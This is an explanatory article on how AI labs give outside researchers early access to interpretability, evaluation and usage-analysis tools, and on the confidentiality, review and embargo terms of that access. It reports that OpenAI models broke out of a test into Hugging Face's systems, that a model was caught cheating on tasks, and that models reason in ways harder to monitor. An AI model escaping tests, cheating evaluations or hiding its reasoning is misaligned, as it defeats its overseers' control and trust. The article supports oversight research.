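# Early access for outside researchers to the safety research tools that AI labs build

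## What these tools are and what early access to them means

AI labs build software for studying their own models, and they let some outside researchers use it, or read drafts describing it, before the public can. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent Neel Nanda an advance draft of a paper on a new way to read a model's internal state. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a rival lab. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda (2026) recounts that he and two researchers he mentors rebuilt the method and tried it on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B model. Anthropic published the paper on 6 July 2026 with a commentary by Nanda that included the results.

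Pre-release access means using a lab's tool, or reading a draft describing it, before the public can. A trusted partner is an outside group that a lab has picked for access others do not have. Nanda had access to a document, but other arrangements go much further. Six people from Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, are to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

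### Three kinds of tool

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activations change with every input, whereas the model's weights (also called parameters) stay fixed after training. An interpretability tool turns activations into something a person can read. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), the method Nanda tested, lists words that the model's internal state makes it more likely to say later. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the prompt is about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answers "8", and partway through the processing the lens lists "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce a written description instead. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic made available to everyone in *Open-sourcing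 circuit tracing tools*, produces a graph of some of the steps between a prompt and an answer.

Evaluation software tests how a model behaves. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, and the software produces scored transcripts of the model acting in it. In Petri, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The software doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it works on any model that accepts messages.

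Usage-analysis tools are for studying how people use models more than the models themselves. A researcher asks a question about many conversations and gets back categories with percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes one such tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), in which Claude answers the researcher's question for every conversation and the researcher sees only the totals. These tools are of little use without the lab's own records. Researchers can use a J-lens or Petri on another company's model, but an outsider who wants to know how people use Claude needs Anthropic to run the analysis.

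### Levels of access

What an outside researcher can do with any of these tools depends on how much of the model they can access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the activations from a few layers. White-box access gives the researcher all the weights and activations.

Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, because its parameters are free to download, run and inspect. Claude and OpenAI's flagship models are not open-weight, so the interpretability tools that labs release to the public tend to run on another developer's model or on a small one. Outsiders therefore get the method without the model on which the lab developed it. For example, Anthropic demonstrated its public circuit tracing library on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, and its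 public J-lens demo also uses open-weight models.

The labels don't clearly cover the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, counts reading this text as a black-box method. But labs do not always show users the raw text, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists it among the privileges that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had to negotiate. Someone arranging access does better to list the exact materials than to ask for a "level".

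The difference between the levels also matters more and more. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If that continues, people who can read only outputs will miss more and depend more on the labs for activations and the tools to interpret them.

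### Access to a tool and access to a model

Outside researchers can get early access to a tool without early access to an unreleased model, or the reverse. The same agreement often covers both, and people talk about them as if they were one thing.

Nanda had early access to the method but used it on Qwen, a model already open to anyone. The three groups in the Anthropic Insights pilot, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR, were in a similar position. Each studied roughly 250,000 conversations that people had already had with Claude.

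Outside researchers were bringing their own methods to labs' models before labs began sharing tools with them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have used their own methods to test early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) since GPT-4. The labs taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise gave METR their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Outsiders can also bring their own tools for white-box work. The interpretability company Goodfire is bringing its platform into OpenAI to analyse model internals, under terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

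For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff can review alignment evaluations that OpenAI has never published and work with at least one model that exists only inside the company. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information in general, but it does not let Transluce publish any results on internal-only models.

Readers learn very little from the phrase "the researchers had early access" unless they know whether the access was to a tool or to an unreleased model. Early use of a tool can produce evidence about whether the tool works, but evidence about how an unreleased model behaves has to come from someone who had that model.

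### Reproduction, replication and independent verification

Reproduction is getting the same result again on the same model or data. For example, someone reproduces a result if they download Gemma-2-2b, run the demo notebook that Anthropic published with its circuit tracing library, and get the same graphs. Nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the J-lens results on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access, because Claude's activations stay on systems that Anthropic controls.

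Replication is testing the same claim on a different model or on new data, as Nanda did with Qwen. Success suggests that the finding is not a quirk of one model. Failure is harder to interpret, since the second model may simply be different. Nanda called Qwen a weaker model and said some results should differ on it. Writers often use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely. For example, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that appeared after the paper, offers to "reproduce" a small example on an open model, which is a replication if the original result came from Claude.

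Independent verification is a check whose design, execution and publication are outside the control of the party under scrutiny. A replication may or may not qualify, depending on who controls it. A reader's comment under Nanda's review describes a modest check that does qualify. The commenter tested whether the public J-lens for Qwen 2.5 7B could detect the model silently following a hint, and set the pass mark in advance. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that only counts words, and that gap was too small to pass. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one forum comment about one small model. But Anthropic had no control over the test and could not have blocked publication of the result. The commenter also didn't need early access, because the tool was public.

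Trusted partners usually have more to work with but less control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR drew its own conclusions and could share the main ones freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings relied on the removed material. Readers therefore get an outside judgement but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is even further from independent verification, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

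### Why labs hold tools back, and why outsiders want them early

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. In the usage pilot, Anthropic altered or removed a few categories for the first reason, because they described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

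User privacy is another obstacle to sharing usage data. Anthropic presented Clio as its solution, and none of the outside groups saw a raw conversation.

A lab can also reasonably hold back a tool because the work is unfinished. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the J-lens research with Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, while the paper was still changing. Their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses a different typeface for some passages to mark findings that arrived after their first draft. Had they published in May, they would have been criticising an outdated version of the paper. Code changes in the same way, and a lab that shares an early version may have to support it or explain its bugs.

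Competition is another reason for withholding information. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be right, and a safety-minded outsider might even agree with the aim. But this reason is the hardest to check, because most of the people who could judge whether a passage would help a competitor are not allowed to read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but also says that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. It proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to information the public cannot have.

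Outside researchers want early access partly because some problems are over, or out of reach, by the time of a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that testing the final version comes too late for those. Early access to a paper or tool also gives outsiders a chance to change it, whereas a critic who first reads a paper when it is published can at best hope for a follow-up. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache complained that nobody had shown whether a concept enters the model's "workspace" all at once, as their theory of the brain requires, or gradually. The paper they were commenting on was published with an analysis of that question, and they say it changed partly in response to their queries.

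Outsiders also have their own questions. Anthropic concedes that labs' published usage analyses often address the labs' questions instead, while public collections of conversations skew towards casual use. Brundage and colleagues find a similar gap in safety testing, where the public can rarely learn the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Early access also gives researchers a head start. Nanda's team found a new effect in Qwen and had preliminary results ready when the paper came out, before most other researchers had heard of the method.

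The terms of outside researchers' access are mostly private. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they say developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Main releases and arrangements, May 2025 to November 2026

- May 2025: Anthropic releases its circuit tracing library for open-weight models.
- October 2025: Anthropic releases Petri; the UK AI Security Institute had already used a pre-release version in its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5.
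- December 2025: Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope 2, interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma 3 models.
- By 8 May 2026: Anthropic releases the NLAs of *Natural Language Autoencoders* for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.
- 19 May 2026: METR publishes its risk report on several labs' internal models.
- 6 July 2026: Anthropic publishes the J-lens paper, with code, a demo and the invited commentaries.
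- 26 August 2026: Anthropic reports on the pilot that gave three outside groups results from Anthropic Insights.
- 18 September 2026: Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces evaluators who will work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that it has started giving a METR team employee-like access.
- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its redacted assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.
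- 13 November 2026: Transluce announces its six-week pilot at OpenAI.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

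## Choosing what to share and with whom

A lab with an unfinished tool can show outsiders only a document, or it can let them work in its offices. Between those extremes, it can share the code, or run outsiders' questions on its own systems and send back the answers. Deeper access lets outsiders check more, but it takes more staff time and exposes more of the lab's secrets.

### From a draft to a desk

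Sharing an advance draft takes the lab almost no effort. Outside readers can test the argument, ask for missing experiments and rebuild the method on an open-weight model, as Nanda did with the J-lens, but they can't check anything the lab left out of the draft.

OpenAI has used a more demanding version of this, which it calls methodology review. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further. Few organisations outside the big labs could have run those experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). So over several weeks OpenAI gave outside assessors its test records and details of its training approach, and asked for criticism. It changed the final procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. But the assessors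 were still judging runs that OpenAI had designed and carried out.

Outsiders who have prototype code can choose the models and scenarios themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute could when it had Petri before release. They find bugs, as well as settings that only make sense inside the lab. The code is most of what anyone needs for an evaluation tool like Petri, but much less of what they need for an interpretability tool, because outsiders can run the code only on models whose activations they can get. The lab can't take the code back, and people may judge the tool by faults that its developers were about to fix.

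A lab can also keep everything on its own machines and run queries for the outsider, as Anthropic did in its usage-data pilot. Software can do part of this through "structured access", where researchers send requests to an interface that returns permitted results and never hands over the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outsider can still work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities the model returns. Outsiders, for their part, have to trust the lab to run their queries as written.

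Outside staff who work in the lab can examine internal models and training records and talk to the people who made them. Because many evaluators work for several companies, they may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire, on-site reading rooms and a single employee who coordinates the visit. These safeguards also take staff time, and a lab may have nobody free who knows how to set them up.

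| Form of access | What the outsider can check | What stays out of reach | What the lab risks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance draft | The reasoning, and whether the method works on an open-weight model | Results on the lab's own model; anything the draft omits | A leaked idea | Little for the lab; weeks for an outsider who rebuilds the method |
| Prototype code | Bugs, settings, and results on models the outsider chooses | The lab's own runs and unreleased models | Copies it can't recall; a reputation for bugs | Support from the developers; the outsider's computing |
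| Queries run by the lab | Answers to the outsider's own questions about private data or internals | Raw records; whether the lab ran the query correctly | Leaks of private or technical details | Lab staff and computing for every follow-up |
| Outside staff in the lab | Internal models, training records and staff accounts, within an agreed scope | Everything beyond that scope | Leaked secrets; unwelcome findings | Months of specialists' time, plus equipment and supervision |

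Less access is sometimes better. A researcher who only wants to know whether a new lens reveals anything at all can work with a draft and an open-weight model, and stay free to publish.

### What researchers need and what they get

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish how much access is enough for outside research. They reviewed the kinds of access that published papers had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling outputs, fine-tuning the model (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as the training data.

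The access researchers needed depended heavily on their field. Most evaluation work in 2023 required only sending a model many prompts and collecting the outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability was among the most demanding fields, because researchers often had to change a model's internals as well as read them. For example, when the J-lens lists "spider" before the model answers "8", a researcher has to alter the activations to test whether "spider" affects the answer, which isn't possible if the lab shares only the lens's readings.

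Bucknall and Trager also found that researchers dropped some projects for lack of access, including work on behaviour that only the most capable models show. Others could run their experiments but couldn't explain the results, because they didn't know how the developer had built or trained the model. Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs", interfaces for outside researchers that would offer fine-tuning, the model's scores for each possible next word, and families of related models to compare. Labs would also keep old versions available, because nobody can reproduce a result on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

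More than two years later, evaluators were still getting much less than this. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports and company practice and found that outsiders often had only black-box access, sometimes with chains of thought. Outsiders got limited information about the models, much of which they couldn't verify, and usually had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A review of public reports will miss generous arrangements that neither side disclosed, though labs have little reason to hide them.

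Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They think the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, matches the code's "best practice", and they would reserve it for minor updates and low-risk models. They suggest white-box access and comprehensive information when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

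Labs also stand to gain from deeper access. Evaluators with more time can repeat and debug their tests, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. However, both 2026 papers are about checking models. It is much harder to say how many researchers get early access to the tools themselves, and on what terms.

### OpenAI's offer of assessment during training

In September 2026, after its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company announced that outside groups could assess models during training. Previously, most had been brought in shortly before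 a release.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that OpenAI named no partner, set no start date and gave no terms of access when it announced the plan. It said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, as some already had. It was in talks with METR and with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. That day OpenAI did publish what it expected of assessors, listing four areas to examine and seven principles to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

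OpenAI named four organisations in its November agreements, and their work includes examining training. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can sample checkpoints from that run, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

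This is not the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

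Von Arx's complaint about conversations seems the most serious. An assessor can request a training log only if they know it exists, and they often learn that from someone who mentions it in passing. Even so, six weeks or four months inside a company is much better than a few days of sending prompts.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

Of the four, only Goodfire sells interpretability tools. It is placing its researchers and its platform at OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. In a text that Mowshowitz quotes at length, OpenAI offers assessors in general some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

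Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on. That commitment is loose, whereas Apollo has promised two reports on stated subjects, with an account of the questions it couldn't assess. Goodfire could meet its commitment by publishing a paper on a debugging technique, without ever telling the public whether a training run went wrong.

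OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to work out why the company's models had caused security breaches over the summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the talks as about "a possible acquisition or partnership", and adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The placement may well have come out of those talks. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired, and he counts the refusal in Goodfire's favour.

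Goodfire also has a financial tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which it named among its investors when it announced a $50 million funding round. So a company partly owned by Anthropic is examining the internals of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI, which recently wanted to buy that company, gets the results first. None of this makes Goodfire's findings wrong. Its published work could be the best evidence so far on whether interpretability tools help during the training of a leading model, since most public tests use small open-weight ones. But it would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI's models are safe than a report from an assessor with no commercial interest in either lab.

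### How labs pick their partners

Several of these groups already knew OpenAI well. Apollo had worked with it on training meant to prevent scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). METR had tested OpenAI's monitoring and, with Redwood, had investigated the Hugging Face breach. It makes sense to go back to the same people because both sides know each other's standards, and the outsiders can start work without spending a month learning how the systems fit together.

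A lab will tend to invite back the people it found easy to deal with, and those people know they may be invited again. Readers can't tell whether a lab left out a critic for being unreasonable or merely inconvenient. Business ties make this worse. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, that Accenture staff will evaluate Anthropic, and that Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic itself wrote that pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet, should pay for such work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

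Labs also choose people who know things their own staff don't. OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of its model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice. Anthropic asked Dehaene and Naccache to comment on the J-lens paper. Expertise is probably the best reason to choose someone, because an outside expert can see things that the lab's staff can't. But the lab decides what expertise it lacks, so it won't invite anyone to examine a problem it hasn't noticed. Experts can also have a stake in the answer. The J-lens paper applied the two neuroscientists' theory of the brain to Claude, so they stood to gain if it held up, though they still complained about a missing test.

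Security requirements further limit who can get access. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That's reasonable given what they will see, but it favours established organisations that can spare staff for weeks of work on site over university groups whose students need to publish. If a lab worries about know-how reaching its rivals, its safest partner is one that works for no other lab, but that partner also has the most to lose by annoying the lab.

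An open application process would reach researchers the lab has never heard of, and if the lab publishes its criteria, people can challenge a refusal. Bucknall and Trager's research APIs would need a process like this, since only trusted researchers with relevant projects would get the deeper features. But the lab still writes the criteria, applicants will propose what they think it wants, and someone has to read all the applications. Open calls therefore suit drafts and prototype code best, because a poor choice there does little damage.

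However a lab chooses its partners, outsiders normally see only the ones it accepted. Transluce has said it will publish which of its requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. A lab could similarly publish how many groups asked for access, how many it turned away, and why.

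## Writing the agreement: confidentiality, review and embargo

After a lab picks a partner, the two sides usually sign an agreement on what the partner must keep secret, what the lab may check before publication, and when the partner may publish. Anthropic hasn't published the contracts for its 2026 usage-data pilot, but it has described them in some detail.

### The agreements for the usage-data pilot

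According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company drafted an agreement with each of its three partners, at Stanford, Oxford and METR. The partners chose the questions and designed the studies. Anthropic kept the right to review their work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It had no other say in the content, and the partners could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

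The list is valuable mainly because it limits Anthropic to four grounds for objecting to a passage. The partner can ask which ground an objection falls under, and making Claude look bad isn't one of them. Anthropic also seems to have used its rights sparingly. The partners had about 60 days to analyse their results and share a first write-up, and Anthropic then asked for some corrections to their descriptions of how its tool works.

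A lab that can't remove material from a paper may still control the data behind it. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed every study design before the full run, and its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, had the final say on which results to hand over. The company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories. That may well have been the right decision, but Oxford couldn't check it without the conversations, which it didn't have. A partner should therefore negotiate the terms for receiving data as carefully as the terms for publishing.

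### Which grounds for review can stretch

User privacy is the narrowest of the four grounds, because Anthropic has published a test for it. Its privacy threat model lists the harms that count, such as linking a named person to their use of Claude or exposing sensitive information about a small, identifiable group. The test also covers organisations' secrets, such as unannounced product plans. Unflattering findings about users in general don't count. If a study found that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners, Anthropic would treat that as a research result. A research partner can therefore ask which person, group or organisation a sentence would expose.

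The ground about usage policies also restricts fairly little in a study of usage. Anthropic held back descriptions of how people got around its safeguards, but it shared most of what those people were trying to do. The same ground would restrict someone testing a model with Petri much more, because their best evidence may be the prompts that made the model misbehave. That researcher should settle in advance what they can print, for example the success rate and a general description of the attack.

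The term "research accuracy" is vague. Suppose a partner asks Claude what, if anything, the assistant did wrong in each conversation, then writes that Claude gave poor advice in 40% of conversations about health. Anthropic objects that the figure is inaccurate, with some reason, because its guidance warned partners that the tool's category descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. The partner replies that it gave Claude the option of finding no fault and first tested the question on public conversations. They can't settle the dispute by reading the conversations, because neither partners nor Anthropic's own staff see them when using the tool for research.

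The outcome depends on what the clause means. If the partner only has to describe the tool correctly, it adds a sentence about the known bias and publishes the 40% figure. If Anthropic has to agree that the conclusion follows from the data, the partner has to leave the figure out. The corrections Anthropic requested fit the first meaning, but the wording alone would allow the second. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that companies undergoing audits get structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions.

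The term "confidential information" can be stretched even further, because the lab usually decides what is confidential. METR's sample of coding conversations covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare the two periods. In a hypothetical case, a partner with such a sample notices that tasks suddenly began to take longer on the old model, and works out that Anthropic had cut the computing power behind it without announcing the change. The partner would consider this its own finding, since it used only data that Anthropic had already cleared. Anthropic would consider its use of computing power a trade secret and want the explanation removed, or perhaps the whole result.

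A better-drafted clause would prevent most of this argument. It would define confidential information as what the lab gave the partner and marked as confidential at the time, and it would exclude anything the partner worked out from cleared data, public sources or its own earlier work. Defining it as "any non-public information" is dangerous because a partner's findings are also non-public until they are published.

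Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from METR's November 2026 assessment, and its redactions removed most of METR's key evidence. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to remove.

### Disputes, money and data

Anthropic's account of the pilot does not explain who would have decided if a partner had refused a correction. Without a procedure, a partner who disagrees has to give in or risk breaching the contract. The contract could instead require the lab to object in writing within, say, two weeks, after which the partner may publish. If they still disagree, a person they both trust could decide, or the partner could publish the disputed passage with the lab's reply. For information that can't be made public, Brundage and colleagues suggest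 that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

The choice of reviewers within the lab also matters, because researchers are more likely to argue about the evidence, while a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. In the usage pilot, a research team had the final say on data. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, according to METR (2026).

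Funding can affect a partner's freedom even if the agreement has no clause about content. Anthropic paid for all the runs in the pilot and, where necessary, for the partners' practice runs on public data. METR takes no payment for its assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses those made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. But it also receives "significant free tokens" from AI companies (the small pieces of text by which labs meter the use of their models). It uses these for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An organisation that would have to shrink its research programme without free tokens has a reason to avoid annoying the lab. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An agreement can reduce the pressure by fixing the number of free tokens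 at the start, so that the lab can't reconsider it after reading a draft.

A data retention clause should cover both sides' data. The partner needs to keep enough to answer a critic a year later. In the pilot, Anthropic published the exact outputs the partners had received, so anyone can check the analysis of them. An interpretability researcher would also want to keep activations and code, or at least a guarantee that the lab will preserve them.

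The lab may be able to log the partner's tests and could then train a model to pass them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks for "non-logging guarantees" to protect the integrity of evaluations.

### Terms for evaluators of unreleased models

METR has disclosed its terms for several years, and they have varied widely. It first tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share the findings outside the labs, and it later asked people not to describe the work as an audit. Its agreements since then have variously given the lab a full veto over publication, required the lab's approval, or allowed the lab only to redact.

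| METR's work | What the lab could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep all findings secret | METR called the tests informal pilots without meaningful oversight |
| Four labs' internal models, February to March 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently; no right to approve the report | Labs removed some supporting detail; METR flagged only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
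| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval, and so block conclusions that relied on non-public information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR freely shared its main conclusions; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

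Anthropic had the strongest rights on paper of these labs but removed the least. It redacted nothing from the October review, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that it could have stopped the review altogether. The three METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to protect. METR had much deeper access and better terms for the November assessment, but it lost far more of its evidence. Ranking these arrangements by their clauses alone would be a mistake, but a veto is still a bad thing to sign, because the partner can't know in advance when the lab will want to use it.

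METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied heavily on trust. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and would leave conclusions about risk alone. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI kept to it, and METR published its finding that it had caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An understanding like this is worth writing down because the people who reached it may leave.

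A partner can also tell readers what kind of material the lab removed, with almost no downside. Lucas Sato of METR did this in a forum comment about an earlier report on an OpenAI model, apparently GPT-5. The cuts included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions.

Other evaluators' terms are mostly unpublished. UK AISI says it protects companies' information with government security procedures and code names for each company and test, but it doesn't say whether a company can review or block its reports. Apollo Research's *Our Publishing and Security Norms* covers Apollo's own conduct, such as limiting sensitive information to as few people as practical, but it is no substitute for seeing Apollo's contracts with the labs. Apollo and Transluce have announced some of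 the terms of their placements at OpenAI, but the full agreements do not appear to be public.

Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. METR's staff shouldn't comment on labs on the basis of non-public information, according to its February 2026 account of how it protects confidential information (METR, 2026). They may point out that a lab's published safety policy lacks a particular component, but METR asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab is close to managing a certain task, except in official communication. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that some of the best-informed people in the field have to be careful about joining public arguments about AI.

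### Null and unwelcome results

The right to publish an inconvenient finding is only useful if the partner exercises it. In the early-2026 exercise with four labs, METR didn't need anyone's approval to publish, but it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and rarely pushed back on redactions. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these decisions. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

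METR does publish disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact that review too, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

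Null results go unreported more easily, because nobody has to suppress them. If a new lens finds nothing useful in a model, the lab has little to announce and the partner may prefer to work on something else. Before UK AISI gets access to a model, it writes up its methods, its scoring and the headline claims it expects to make, which amounts to preregistration. A partner could make null results harder to drop by attaching a similar plan to the agreement, with a commitment to report the outcome whatever it is.

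### Embargoes

An embargo is an agreement not to publish or discuss something before a set date. It is separate from review, because a lab can embargo a paper without having any say over its content. An embargo lets the lab finish its work and publish first, and it can give the lab time to fix a fault before people exploit it. It also stops others with access from rushing out a careless version, so a partner with a small team can take several weeks over its experiments.

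Few labs or partners have published how long their embargoes last. The neuroscientists who commented on the J-lens paper were discussing the research with Anthropic more than a month before publication, but the terms on which they and Nanda saw the drafts don't seem to be public. In its exercise with the four labs, METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before its assessors publish, which could mean a long wait unless the contract limits it to a set number of days.

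The usage pilot had something close to an embargo on data. The partners had their results to themselves while they worked, and on 26 August 2026 Anthropic released the same aggregate data to everyone. Its announcement summarised early results from Oxford and METR, which were still writing their papers. Both presumably agreed to this, but it meant that the public first heard about two independent studies from the company that supplied the data. A partner who minds should ask to publish first, or at least to approve any summary of its work.

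Embargoes are hardest on researchers who don't know about them. A doctoral student may be building something very like the lab's new tool. A trusted partner who meets the student at a conference may know that half the thesis is about to become redundant, but can't say so. Even a polite denial may not be allowed, because under METR's rules, confirming that it lacks access to something counts as a possible slip. When the tool is released, the partner already has results, while the student has to start again. A journal might also ask the partner to review the student's paper before the release, which would give the partner a conflict of interest they couldn't explain.

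Early access can also cause problems for a partner who was already working on a similar idea, because they may struggle to prove later that their idea didn't come from the lab's draft. Dated notes help, as does a clause that exempts earlier and independent work.

Delaying a paper about a method by a few weeks does little harm to anyone except competing researchers. Delay is more serious when the finding concerns a model already in use. METR's judgement about the models of 15 July reached the public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Much of that time was probably spent on ordinary work, but any embargo would have lengthened the delay.

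### If the lab cancels the release

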